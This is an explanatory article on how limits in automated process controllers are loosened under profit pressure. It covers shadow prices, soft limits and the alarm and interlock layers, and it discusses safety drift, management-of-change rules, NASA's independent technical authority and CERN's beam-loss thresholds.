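# How the limits on automated controllers get widened under performance pressure

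## The limits an automated controller works within

An automated controller is software that repeatedly chooses settings for a physical or digital system to improve an objective within given limits. In an oil refinery, the settings are mostly valve openings and flow rates, and the objective is to make money. In a large building, the settings may be fan speeds and heating power, and on an electricity grid they may be the output of each power station. People choose the limits, called controller limits, such as a maximum temperature, a minimum pressure or a maximum flow through a line.

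At any moment, the controller is up against only some of its limits. Engineers call a limit active when moving it would change what the controller does. The calculation that finds the best settings also gives each active limit's shadow price, which is the gain from loosening that limit by one unit. The people who run a plant can therefore often see how much a looser limit would earn, but the calculation doesn't estimate the added risk.

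### One cycle of the controller

The standard example is model predictive control, which engineers at Shell Oil and at Adersa developed independently in the 1970s. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) cites a count of more than 4,500 installations by the end of 1999, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants.

In an invented example plant, a furnace heats a reactor. More fuel makes the reactor hotter, and more feed makes it cooler because the reaction absorbs heat. A hotter reactor turns more of the feed into product. The controller adjusts fuel and feed once a minute under a controller limit of 400 °C. An alarm sounds at 405 °C. An interlock, an independent device that stops or blocks an action at a set value, trips (activates) at 415 °C and shuts off the fuel. The equipment's design limit is 430 °C.

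Each minute the controller reads the reactor temperature, the fuel flow, the feed rate and any disturbances it can measure but not influence, such as the temperature of the incoming feed. It compares the reactor temperature with the value its model predicted. If the model predicted 397 °C and the thermometer shows 399, the usual, crude correction is to add two degrees to every later prediction. The controller then checks which settings it can still move, since a valve may already be wide open or an operator may have taken manual control of one.

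The controller then runs two optimizations. The first finds the best steady state, the settings at which the plant would earn the most under current conditions without breaking any limit. The second plans a series of moves toward those settings that avoids swinging the valves too sharply. The controller carries out only the first move and discards the rest of the plan. A minute later it measures the plant again and makes a new plan, using the new measurements to correct its earlier predictions.

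The controller usually sends its moves as targets to simpler control loops that operate the valves. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe a typical plant as having four layers, in which a plant-wide optimizer runs daily, an optimizer for each unit runs hourly, the predictive controller runs every minute and the basic loops run every second.

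### Why the best permitted point usually lies on a limit

In many industrial controllers the first optimization is a linear program. Its model is linear, so one more unit of fuel always adds the same number of degrees, and one more tonne of product always adds the same profit. If a small change in some direction raises profit, a larger change in that direction raises it more, so the search stops only at the edge of the permitted region.

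In the invented reactor, burning more fuel raises profit until the temperature reaches its 400 °C limit. The controller can then raise feed and fuel together and stay at 400 °C, because the feed cools the reactor and the fuel heats it. Production rises this way until the fuel valve is fully open. Beyond this point, extra feed would cool the reactor, and at the assumed prices the loss from cooling would be larger than the gain from feed. The most profitable permitted point is therefore the corner where the temperature limit meets the limit of the valve's travel. Different prices could move it to another corner.

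*Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) works through a small numerical case of this kind. The controller has two settings and limits on three outcomes, but the limits on one outcome never restrict it. The permitted combinations form a four-sided region, and the solution is the corner where one outcome is at its upper limit and another is at its lower limit. The paper also gives the rule that each outcome held at a limit uses up one free setting, so the number of outcomes at their limits equals the number of settings that still have room to move. A controller with 30 settings and 63 limited outcomes can therefore hold at most 30 of those outcomes at their limits at once.

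The same limits can stay active for months. Siang and O'Connor examined an industrial controller of that size minute by minute over 200 days. One of its settings spent 99.4% of the time holding a particular outcome at its high limit, and another was at its own low limit 96.5% of the time. They tabulate six of the thirty settings, chosen to illustrate the method, so the figures show how persistent an active limit can be but give little information about the average one.

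Running a process along its limits does not require predictive control. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) shows that simple single-loop controllers, joined by logic that picks the higher or lower of two signals, can also do this and can switch from one limit to another. Skogestad defines an active constraint in economic terms, as one that should be at its maximum or minimum value for operation to be optimal under current prices and disturbances. In one case study, a cattle barn's fan must keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. The preferred fan speed is 50%, which meets both requirements in ordinary weather, so no limit is active. The best operating point lies on the edge of the allowed region when the objective is linear, such as more throughput or lower cost, but it can lie inside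 the region when there is a preferred middle value, as in the barn, or when the objective is curved (a quadratic program).

The commercial case for these controllers depends on running close to the limits. Qin and Badgwell trace the argument to Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who described some of the first applications in the 1970s. They argued that steadier control earns little by itself, and that the money comes from moving the target closer to a limit once the process varies less. Human operators tend to leave a margin. Richard McCormick, whose firm installs such systems, told Hebert (2012), for *Under the Hood with MPC*, that predictive control removes this margin, that operators quickly lose the feel for running the unit by hand, and that the method is not designed for abnormal situations. Greg McMillan, a control engineer and co-author of McMillan and Weiner's magazine series *Model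 Predictive Control*, lists as a myth the idea that pushing against limits makes a plant stop more often. His reason is that the controller predicts violations and backs away. Neither man offers measurements, but the two claims are compatible. A controller can handle the disturbances its model covers better than a person would and still leave less room for the ones it does not cover.

The margin is the distance between where a system runs and the value at which harm or an automatic stop occurs. If shift crews kept the invented reactor near 390 °C by hand, their margin to the trip was about 25 degrees. A controller that holds it at 400 °C reduces that margin to 15 degrees, even though no limit has changed.

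### The layers, from the inside out

Limits come in layers, and in a well-ordered plant each outer layer acts only after the inner ones have failed. The innermost is the limit that the operator enters on a screen. *A Systematic Approach to Model Predictive Controller Constraint Handling* (Campher, 2011) describes how two widely used commercial packages handle this limit. Operators can change it while the plant runs, and the software checks only that the new value lies within a second, wider set of limits, the engineering limits. At the time of that study, neither package used its own process model to check whether a new limit was achievable alongside the others. In the invented reactor, the operator's limit and the engineer's limit are both 400 °C, so an operator can tighten the limit but not loosen it.

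Operators sometimes tighten limits for poor reasons. Siang and O'Connor report that staff "clamp" a variable when the controller's choices puzzle them, or when its prices or model are wrong, to force it in the direction they want. Mark Darby, a consultant whom McMillan and Weiner interviewed, warns that limits set too narrowly reduce the controller's benefit or hide its faults. A request to widen a limit may therefore be a request to undo an earlier clamp, so the limit's history matters as much as its current value.

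The alarm limit lies outside the controller limits and is the value at which a person must act. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, a summary of the industry standards, an alarm must reach the operator, indicate a malfunction or abnormal condition, and require a timely response, so a threshold that only writes to a log is not an alarm. An alarm setting is also weak evidence about danger. Klein and Thompson, in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, note that plants choose many alarm settings for product quality or ease of operation, and they criticize sites that use those settings in place of documented safe limits.

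The next layer is the interlock, which is part of the plant's protective equipment and must work even if the controller has failed. In a bulletin for plant staff, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) says that safety systems exist to protect the process, not to control it, and that every change to them needs a management-of-change review, the formal examination and approval required before a plant, its procedures or its limits are altered. A plant that regularly relies on the interlock's trip to end a temperature rise is using its protection as a control device.

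The outermost layer is the design limit of the equipment. The gap between the trip point and the design limit, 15 degrees in the example, exists because a reactor keeps heating for a while after the fuel stops and because thermometer readings can be wrong. Klein and Thompson caution against assuming there is more room beyond the design limit. Some processes have a buffer before the worst consequences begin, but in many the safe limit is the point where harm becomes possible. United States regulations require hazardous plants to document both operating limits and safe limits. Klein and Thompson still find sites with a single list that doesn't show which kind of limit each number is.

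| Value in the invented reactor | Layer | What happens there | Does the controller calculate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 °C | Controller limit (operator's and engineer's) | The controller cuts fuel or adds feed | Yes |
| 405 °C | Alarm limit | An operator must respond | No |
| 415 °C | Interlock | The furnace trips | No |
| 430 °C | Design limit | Damage becomes possible | No |

The last column matters in practice because the optimization includes only the 400 °C limit unless an engineer also enters 405, 415 and 430 °C as separate limits. If someone changes 400 to 410, the next cycle moves the reactor toward 410 °C as readily as it held 400 °C. The alarm then sounds continuously, and the operator has nothing to correct because the controller is working as configured. The alarm no longer meets the definition above, and the natural next proposal is to raise its threshold.

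### Hard limits and soft limits

Even the controller limit can be soft, meaning that the controller may break it at a penalty in its objective. A hard limit is one that every solution must satisfy. Limits on settings are normally hard, since a valve cannot open beyond 100%. Limits on outcomes such as temperature are normally soft, because a hard limit can leave the controller's problem with no solution. This would happen if a disturbance pushed the reactor to 403 °C and no permitted change in fuel or feed could bring it back below 400 within the next minute. According to MathWorks' *Specify Constraints*, the manual page of a common software package, the controller then returns an error and leaves its settings unchanged, and the plant may lose control altogether if the cause persists. MathWorks therefore advises users to soften all limits on outcomes.

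The softening adds a slack *s*, the amount by which the predicted temperature exceeds the limit. The rule "temperature at most 400" becomes "temperature at most 400 + *s*", and the objective gains a penalty that grows with *s*. Suppose each degree above 400 °C earns €10 an hour and the penalty is *w* times *s* squared. The controller then maximizes 10*s* − *ws*², which gives *s* = 10/(2*w*). With *w* = 5 the reactor settles at 401 °C. With *w* = 1 it settles at 405 °C, on the alarm, while the screen still shows a limit of 400. A squared penalty is close to zero for the first fraction of a degree, so some violation always improves an objective that includes both the gain and the penalty. The textbook formula that Seborg and colleagues give for the steady-state target combines the two in this way.

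A penalty proportional to the excess behaves differently, and *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) contains a recent example of that form. A penalty above €10 per degree keeps the reactor at 400 °C whenever possible, while a smaller one has no effect on the temperature, so the reactor heats up until another limit stops it.

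Someone can thus widen a limit in effect by changing a weight instead of the limit itself. In the MathWorks package, a softness value of 0 makes a limit hard, 1 is average and 20 is very soft. Qin and Badgwell record dissatisfaction with trading one violation against another in this way, since some limits matter far more than others, and several vendors responded by ranking limits so that the controller gives up the least important first. Changing a rank can also weaken a limit. In one of the packages that Campher describes, engineers rank each limit, and the controller ignores any limit ranked 9999.

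A designer can also rank limits deliberately and openly, deciding in advance which one yields, under what condition and how far. In a colder-weather version of Skogestad's barn, the fan stops holding carbon dioxide below its limit of 1,000 parts per million once the heater is at full power and the temperature has fallen to 0 °C. A second limit, at 3,000, takes priority over warmth because the cows fall ill above it.

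A limit in the calculation, whether soft or hard, applies to predicted values. Seborg and colleagues point out that the real temperature can cross a limit even when the predicted temperature stays within it, because the model is imperfect. Some of the gap between 400 and 405 °C has to allow for that error.

### Three routes to a wider limit

Raising a controller's limit soon brings the reactor to the limits set by the layers outside the controller, which people loosen in three main ways. They can change an alarm setting so that the alarm no longer alerts an operator at a temperature that used to trigger it. They can bypass an interlock by switching it off or ignoring its signal while the reactor keeps running. Or they can grant an exception, which is written permission to run outside a rule or limit, usually for a stated time.

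## How a controller shows what a limit costs

The shadow price strengthens the case for widening the limit by any of these three routes, because it measures how much performance is lost to the present limit. A small linear program for the invented reactor shows where the figure comes from and over what range it holds.

### The price of one degree

This example changes the reactor in two ways. The plant has fitted a larger fuel valve, so fuel supply is no longer the first limit reached. Customers also cap the unconverted feed in the product, so a higher feed rate requires a hotter reactor. At 400 °C the reactor can process 100 tonnes of feed an hour and still meet the cap, and each extra degree allows 1 more tonne an hour. A compressor downstream can handle the gas from up to 110 tonnes of feed an hour. Each tonne of feed earns $80 after all costs.

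Write *F* for the feed rate in tonnes an hour and *T* for the temperature, which the controller sets through the fuel. Each minute the controller solves this problem:

- maximize 80*F*
- product quality: *F* ≤ 100 + (*T* − 400)
- controller limit: *T* ≤ 400
- compressor: *F* ≤ 110

The best point is 400 °C and 100 tonnes, which earns $8,000 an hour. With the controller limit at 401 °C, the best point would be 101 tonnes and $8,080. The shadow price of the temperature limit is therefore $80 an hour for each degree, or $1,920 a day and $0.70 million over a year of uninterrupted running.

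The software can find this price without solving the problem again. At the best point, the profit from one more unit of anything must equal the total price of the limits it uses up, or the controller could still gain by moving. One more tonne of feed earns $80 and uses up one unit each of the quality and compressor limits, so those two prices add up to $80. One more degree earns nothing by itself, but it uses up a unit of the temperature limit and frees a unit of the quality limit, so those two prices are equal. The compressor still has room for 10 tonnes, and a limit with room to spare has a price of zero. The quality and temperature limits therefore each have a price of $80.

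The price stays at $80 an hour per degree for ten degrees, which together are worth $800 an hour, or about $7.0 million a year. At 410 °C the feed reaches the compressor's limit of 110 tonnes, and further heat earns nothing. Once the temperature limit is above 410 °C, its price is zero and the compressor limit has the $80 price instead. A plant that uses these prices to choose which limits to loosen will keep finding new ones to loosen.

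The list is misleading when the temperature limit is exactly 410 °C. Raising either the temperature limit or the compressor limit alone would then earn nothing, but raising both by one unit would earn $80. The two prices only have to add up to $80, so the software may print any split between them.

Siang and O'Connor write the price of a limit in an industrial controller as a sum with one term for each setting that still has room to move. Each term is the setting's cost multiplied by the distance the setting would travel if the limit moved by one unit. In their small numerical case, a price of about 56 is the difference between a gain of 81 from one setting and a loss of 25 from the other. The second setting costs only 0.1 per unit, against 12.5 for the first, but it has to travel 251 units for each unit of the limit. If its true cost were 0.2 instead of the configured 0.1, the price would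 fall by almost half, to about 31, while the same two limits stayed active.

### What the price leaves out

The hypothetical reactor runs 15 degrees below the trip temperature at 400 °C and 5 degrees below it at 410 °C. The program's shadow price is $80 for each of those ten degrees, although the first takes a fifteenth of the remaining margin and the tenth takes a sixth. Someone chose 400 °C to reduce the chance that a disturbance carries the reactor past the trip and the design limit, but the objective has no term for that chance. A full account would subtract the added expected cost of accidents from the $80, so even with a perfect model and correct prices, the shadow price is only an upper bound on what the extra degree is worth.

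The omission matters most for limits that exist only for safety. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a limit on a catalytic cracker at the Burnaby Refinery in Canada. The cracker breaks heavy oil into lighter products on hot catalyst powder, which circulates between a reaction section and a regenerator. The pressure difference across one valve must stay above a minimum, or oil can flow backwards into the regenerator and explode.

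During an upset, that pressure difference sat at its lower limit. The controller would normally have raised it first by adjusting the pressure balance between the two vessels, but that balance had also reached a limit. The remaining choices were to cut the feed or lower the reaction temperature. Under the costs that engineers had configured, lowering the temperature was cheaper, so the controller lowered it repeatedly over about 14 hours. The plant normally earns most with the reaction temperature at its upper limit, so the safety limit on the pressure difference was costing money the whole time. A price list printed during those hours would have shown a gain from lowering that safety limit. Such a limit has a price only while it is active, which is when it is keeping the plant away from the hazard.

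### Software that ranks limits by value

Commercial controllers report a shadow price for each constrained variable, according to Siang and O'Connor, but the figures are easy to miss. The Burnaby controller has 44 inputs and 64 outcomes. In another case, which Elnawawi and colleagues traced, the controller cut the feed at the front of the unit because a column far downstream had reached its pressure-drop limit. An engineer without long experience of that unit might have searched through a hundred variables to find the connection. Most commercial packages present the information in static tables, which engineers supplement with private spreadsheets. A clearer display proposed in 2002 was used less than expected.

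*Model predictive controller solution analysis process* (Peterson, Punuru and colleagues, 2011), a United States patent assigned to ExxonMobil Research and Engineering, describes software meant for any user, from an operator to a manager. For each active limit, the software calculates how far the limit could move before another becomes active, and names that next limit. It then multiplies the distance by the shadow price to show what relaxing the limit would be worth. The user can replace the controller's own price with one from a planning program.

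The distance depends on which outer limits the user includes in the calculation. The patent lists operator, engineering, equipment and safety limits, along with the range of the measuring instrument. In its example, a user deselects the engineering limit and relies on the instrument's range instead. In the invented reactor, the operator's and the engineer's limits are both 400 °C, so with the engineering limit selected, the distance and the value are both zero. If the user replaces it with the alarm setting of 405 °C, the distance is 5 degrees and the value is $400 an hour. If the user selects only the instrument's range, the compressor ends the gain after 10 degrees and the value is $800 an hour, or $7.0 million a year.

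The widest selection is suited to studying whether to buy a larger compressor or stronger equipment, and Siang and O'Connor list capital projects as one use of such estimates. On a control-room screen, the same figure looks like money the current shift is losing. The patent shows that engineers devised the method, but not how many plants adopted it or which selections they used.

Some optimizers go further and loosen limits by themselves. *Constraint and limit feasibility handling in a process control system optimizer* (Blevins, Nixon and colleagues, 2008), a patent assigned to Fisher-Rosemount Systems, describes a systematic procedure for relaxing or redefining limits when no solution satisfies all of them. The procedure does not depend on a forecast of extra profit.

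Newer programs that explain a controller's actions also use shadow prices. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) uses them to identify the limit behind each action. This method identified the active limits with 96 to 98% accuracy for a building's heating and cooling system and for a chemical process, both of which had hard limits. The paper's greenhouse controller enforced its comfort range through penalties in the objective, so the solver returned no shadow price for the range, and the program had to simulate what would happen without the action. A limit softened in this way has no shadow price, although it may still be costing money.

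### A refinery tool that compares prices with documented limits

A limit's price doesn't show whether its current value is the intended one. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, built with the refining company Slovnaft, that also compares current limits with intended ones. The controller runs the column that separates a catalytic cracker's products. It handles 47 variables, and the tool covers 58 limits, a high and a low one for each of 19 outcomes and 10 settings.

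The analysis gives each limit two values. The "ideal" value comes from the controller's technical documentation. The "real" value is the one operators have set temporarily, usually to steady some part of the plant during a disturbance. When an hour's data arrive, the tool recomputes the best steady state, finds the shadow price of every active limit and compares each limit's ideal and real values. It advises the engineer to keep the limit if the two values match and to return to the documented value if they differ.

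The study covers 48 hourly points and works through one in detail. Eight of the 58 limits were active at that point. One of the eight was a soft limit that an outcome had already exceeded, so the analysis left it out and ranked the other seven. In the table, CV marks an outcome and MV marks a setting.

| Rank | Limit | Computed price | Operators' value | Documented value | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
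| 1 | MV 2, high | 24,000,000 | Same as documented | | Keep |
| 2 | CV 10, low | 21,000,000 | Same as documented | | Keep |
| 3 | MV 4, low | 810,000 | Same as documented | | Keep |
| 4 | CV 20, high | 9,999 | 368 | 369 | Return |
| 5 | CV 8, high | 9,999 | 316 | 326 | Return |
| 6 | CV 14, low | 1,380 | Same as documented | | Keep |
| 7 | CV 1, high | 100 | 191.5 | 195 | Return |

The tool leaves the three limits with the highest prices where they are. Someone going by price alone would have started with MV 2, whose price is 2,400 times that of the first limit the tool recommends moving. All three limits on the return list are high limits that operators had set below the documented value. Operators had tightened CV 20 for 12 hours and then restored it, and Vargan and colleagues recommend a closer look at the other two.

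They also checked whether a shadow price, which strictly holds only for a tiny move, still holds for moves of this size. For each of the three limits, they solved the whole problem again at the documented value and divided the change in the objective by the change in the limit. Two results matched the shadow price and the third differed by 6.8%. The limits ranked in the same order under both methods at every hour. They expect the two methods to disagree for larger moves, as they do in the invented reactor at 410 °C.

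The prices should be read with some caution because the paper gives no currency for them. A soft limit with a proportional penalty cannot have a price above that penalty, because the controller would break the limit first. The two identical prices of 9,999 and the round 100 may therefore be penalties that engineers entered. Ranking by price alone also ties CV 20 with CV 8, although CV 8 would move ten times as far and release ten times as much value. One of the paper's figures for CV 8 must be wrong, because a move from 316 to 326 is about 3%, but the largest change reported is 1.83%.

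As a safeguard, the refinery's procedure doesn't advise moving a limit past its documented value, even if the limit's price is still high. That value records how engineers designed the controller to run, and it may or may not be based on a safety study.

### Which way operators move limits

Vargan and colleagues remark that operators usually tighten limits and only sometimes relax them, which matches other accounts of daily practice. Siang and O'Connor add that staff clamp the limits on settings more often than those on outcomes. Elnawawi and colleagues trace many clamps to faulty instruments or local conditions. Conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the clamp. Each forgotten clamp leaves the controller with one fewer setting to adjust, and it may then cut the feed or use more steam. A tool that shows what limits cost can therefore correct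 needless caution as well as erode safety margins.

None of the three papers reports how often operators tighten a limit and how often they widen one, and a published rate from elsewhere is hard to find. The data for a count exist, since Elnawawi and colleagues plot the upper and lower limits of each variable from records that the Burnaby controller makes every minute. Until someone counts, "usually" is based on the experience of engineers who maintain these controllers.

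That experience probably understates how much limits are widened. Operators can tighten limits much more freely than they can loosen them, because the engineering limit caps what they can enter. Engineers who raise the engineering limit or lower a penalty weight do so outside the control room, in files that an analysis of operators' habits would not cover. These studies also focus on lost profit, and a limit that is too loose causes none. The rule in the Slovnaft tool would flag a relaxed limit, but only while that limit was active. The tool charts losses on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show the negative loss that a limit beyond its documented value would produce.

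### Rasmussen's model of drift

Individual clamps and corrections do not determine which way a whole plant moves over the years. The best-known account of that longer movement is Rasmussen's (1997) *Risk management in a dynamic society*, which draws on decades of safety research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen describes daily work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe work. Within these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do a job and keep trying small variations, which he compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas.

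Managers press for lower costs, and workers learn for themselves which methods take less effort. These steady pressures push work away from economic failure and overload, and so toward the boundary of safe performance. If crossing that boundary is irreversible, an accident can follow.

Rasmussen argues that the several independent defenses in hazardous plants hide the movement. A breach of one defense has no immediate visible effect, because the others still hold. One person's margin for error then depends on which defenses other people have already weakened, often in departments that the person never deals with. His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate decisions about added equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, berths and sailing schedules had reduced the ship's stability and changed the docking routine. Each decision was meant to save money or time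 in its own department. Any of several ordinary slips could then have triggered the accident, so preventing the one that did would only have delayed it.

In the invented reactor, the equivalent would be an engineer raising the controller limit, a shift supervisor raising the alarm setting to stop the noise, and a maintenance crew bypassing the trip during a repair. Each relies on the two layers that the others are removing.

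Rasmussen's evidence consists of accident investigations, including court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. These cases support the claim that major accidents often follow a long drift. They cannot be used to estimate how often drift ends in an accident, because organizations that drifted and then corrected themselves leave no court reports.

The refinery accounts also complicate one part of Rasmussen's model, in which the wish for less effort pushes operations toward the boundary. In a control room without predictive control, that wish often keeps operators away from the limits because, as Elnawawi and colleagues note, holding a unit at five or ten limits by hand is very difficult. A predictive controller takes over that effort, so the pressure to cut costs remains without the reluctance that used to oppose it.

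*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applies the model to hospitals and adds a second line inside the true boundary, marking the margin that an organization accepts as its working limit. This line moves sharply inward after a publicized accident and drifts outward through long quiet periods, because people cross it, nothing happens, and crossing it becomes normal. In one of the paper's cases, staff canceled an operation after the patient was already under anesthesia, because no intensive-care bed would be free afterwards. It had become routine to start surgery expecting a bed to become free.

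Some systems run far from the boundary, while others run close to it and stay safe by keeping their movements small. A well-tuned predictive controller is the second kind.

### Measuring the gain against measuring the risk

Rasmussen treats safety as a control problem and writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." By that test, the channel for profit is excellent. The controller shows a separate shadow price for each limit every minute, in money. After a change, a flow meter shows the extra feed within the hour.

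No comparable figure exists for the risk of a rare accident. If moving the reactor's limit to 410 °C raised the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, ten years without an accident would still be 99.0% likely, compared with 99.9% at the old limit. Operators could therefore learn almost nothing from an accident-free decade about which of the two risks the plant faced. Over the same decade, the extra feed would earn $70 million.

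*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through a hypothetical automated system that taxis aircraft. To get more aircraft through in clear weather, an airport might accept larger deviations from the planned path or let the automation stay engaged for longer after a fault. Both changes would breach requirements in the safety case, the documented argument on which the system's approval rested. If throughput improved and there were no mishaps, the people involved would stop seeing the changes as breaches. The paper treats such changes as operational trade-offs, made without any intent to subvert safety.

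Distance to a limit is easier to measure than risk, but it misleads when the limit can move. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) tracks drift in software that retries failed requests under a cap on the share of attempts that are retries. It splits each change in the distance to the cap into the part due to the cap moving and the part due to the system moving. In two recorded runs, retries stood at 16.67% under a 50% cap, rising in one run and falling in the other. Lowering the caps to 20% reduced the calculated distance from 1.394 to 0.193 on the paper's scale, although the software was running exactly as before.

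In the reactor, the same subtraction does not show the lost margin. If the limit rises by 10 degrees, the controller raises the temperature by 10 degrees, so the distance between them is zero before and after. The loss shows only in the distance to a value that has not changed, such as the 415 °C trip. Krasnovsky cautions that the link between the caps and service failure has not yet been established, so the method measures closeness to a declared number rather than to harm.

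Safety researchers disagree about how far better measurement can close the gap. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that design can prevent it or leading indicators, which are measurements that worsen before an accident happens, can detect it in operation. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* accepts the need for such indicators but reports that good ones remain hard to find, possibly because complex systems obscure the mechanisms that lead to harm. The two positions are compatible for a plant like the invented reactor, where engineers understand well how an accident would happen, but they are further apart for systems whose ways of failing nobody has worked out.

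Rasmussen proposes identifying the boundaries of safe operation explicitly and making them visible to the people working near them. He expects people to use up any extra margin that designers simply add, and he suggests that running close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding large margins that decay unpredictably under pressure. This is a serious argument for tight automatic control, and sometimes for a wider limit, but it holds only if the visible boundary is the dangerous one. Cook and Rasmussen write that the exact position of the real boundary is uncertain and that only accidents reveal it unambiguously. The reactor's controller displays 400 °C to the degree, but it doesn't show the temperature at which a particular disturbance would become uncontrollable.

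When accidents are too rare to count, plants can instead count how often each defense fails by itself, as Rasmussen points out. In the reactor, staff can record how often the thermometer reads wrongly, how often and by how much the temperature overshoots its limit, how long operators take to answer the alarm, and whether the trip works when tested. These figures take months to accumulate, while an accident rate would take centuries. But they don't give a price per degree to compare with the $80, and someone has to collect them deliberately, whereas the controller produces the shadow price automatically every cycle.

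## Assigning authority over each limit

Everyone who can open the controller's screen can see a shadow price, while only the people who ask for risk figures see them. Whether a limit moves therefore depends a good deal on who may approve the move and what else that person is responsible for. The limit owner is the person or body who must approve a change to a given limit. Limits in different layers of one plant can have different owners, and the owner need not be the person who types in the new value.

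The person who knows most about a limit often isn't the one with the best incentives for setting it. The operator of the invented reactor knows that a thermometer has been drifting since Tuesday and can act within a minute, but works for a manager whose production figures improve when the limit rises. An engineer in the safety department has no production target, but may not hear about the thermometer until a week later. The choice also depends on the hazard beyond the limit, because a plant can recover from a spoiled batch but may not recover from a ruptured vessel.

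### What US law requires

The main US rule on the subject is 29 CFR 1910.119, which applies to plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text of the rule, contains these duties for the employer:

- Paragraph (d) requires a written record of "safe upper and lower limits for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions," with an evaluation of what happens when the process leaves them.
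- Paragraph (f) requires operating procedures that state the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps that correct or avoid a deviation.
- Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any change, these procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures that need rewriting, the time the change will last, and the authorization it needs.
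- Paragraph (l) also requires the employer to inform and train the affected workers before startup and to update the written limits if the change alters them.

The only exemption in paragraph (l) is for a "replacement in kind," which means a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

Under the guidance attached to the rule, operators need the flexibility to run the process safely within the established limits, but any operation outside them needs review and approval. Changes that need review include changes in alarms and interlocks, revisions to computer programs, and new operating conditions that improve yield. Raising the reactor's limit to process more feed would therefore need review. Under the guidance, a checklist review by an authorized person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a hazard study and approval from operations,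 maintenance and safety.

The rule requires the employer to write down who must give the authorization but doesn't specify who that should be. Nothing in paragraph (l) prevents a company from naming the production manager for every limit in the plant. The rule also governs the procedure for moving a limit but sets no temperatures, so the employer chooses the number.

The table shows one workable assignment for the reactor, assuming that its written operating procedures give 400 °C as the upper operating limit.

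| Layer | Limit owner | What must happen before anyone loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 °C, as the operator enters it | Shift operator | Nothing, up to the engineer's limit |
| 400 °C, as the engineer's limit, with its penalty weight and rank | Unit manager, on the process engineer's proposal | Management-of-change review |
| 405 °C alarm | Unit manager and safety department together | The same review, with a check that operators still have time to respond |
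| 415 °C trip | Safety department | The same review, with a new hazard study |
| 430 °C design limit | Equipment engineers outside the unit | A new design calculation |

The penalty weight and the rank are in the same row as the engineer's limit because lowering either one also loosens that limit. Authority over the trip goes to a department that isn't responsible for output.

### NASA's independent technical authority

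NASA adopted that kind of separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow such debris, but foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of Challenger, calls this normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because no disaster follows.

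In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced part of the problem to the Space Shuttle Program's control over its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, including waivers of those requirements. Managers who needed to meet a launch date could therefore waive a requirement that would delay it. NASA's safety engineers depended for much of their funding on the programs they were supposed to check.

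The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted this authority to decide which events counted as anomalies. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit one of the booster rockets, but the program had not classed this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required it to resolve the problem formally. An owner who controls a limit but doesn't decide what counts as a violation can miss most of the important violations.

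NASA set up its technical authority in 2005 under its chief engineer. It later divided the role among engineering, safety, and health and medical branches, which are funded separately from the projects they oversee. A technical authority who disagrees with a project manager can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

The flight record can't show whether the separation made the shuttle safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had lost two in its first 113 flights, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would still happen about two times in three. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a longer run could not have isolated the effect of the new authority. The argument for the separation rests on the investigators' account of how decisions were going wrong.

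### The ceiling and the factor at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, divides authority over a single trip value between two owners. Almost 4,000 detectors around the ring measure radiation from protons that stray out of the beam. Too much stray beam heats a superconducting magnet until it quenches, or stops being superconducting, and a larger loss can damage equipment. When a detector's signal crosses its threshold, the protection system dumps the beam within three turns. Every unnecessary dump takes time away from physics, which creates performance pressure.

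*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes each detector threshold as part of a protection configuration, with separate values for different averaging times and, in the original design, for 32 ranges of beam energy. CERN's *BLM threshold* (2021) gives 12 averaging times, which makes 384 values for each detector, or about 1.5 million around the ring.

The limit in force at each detector is a master threshold multiplied by a monitor factor that specialists set. Holzer (2010), presenting the scheme to a CERN review, defines the master threshold as the highest value that anyone can apply. The settings database rejects any factor above 1, and only a few people have the role needed to change it. Changing a master threshold requires the agreement of both the detector experts and the machine-protection working group.

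In the early years, the master thresholds for superconducting magnets were typically three times the estimated quench level and, for losses lasting up to a tenth of a second, no more than a tenth of the damage level. A factor of 0.1, also typical then, set the actual trip level at 0.3 times the quench level. Whoever controlled the factor could raise the trip level tenfold and cause some quenches, but could not exceed the master threshold, which protects the magnet. Recovering from a quench takes hours, so a small group can weigh that risk against lost running time, but damage could stop operation for months.

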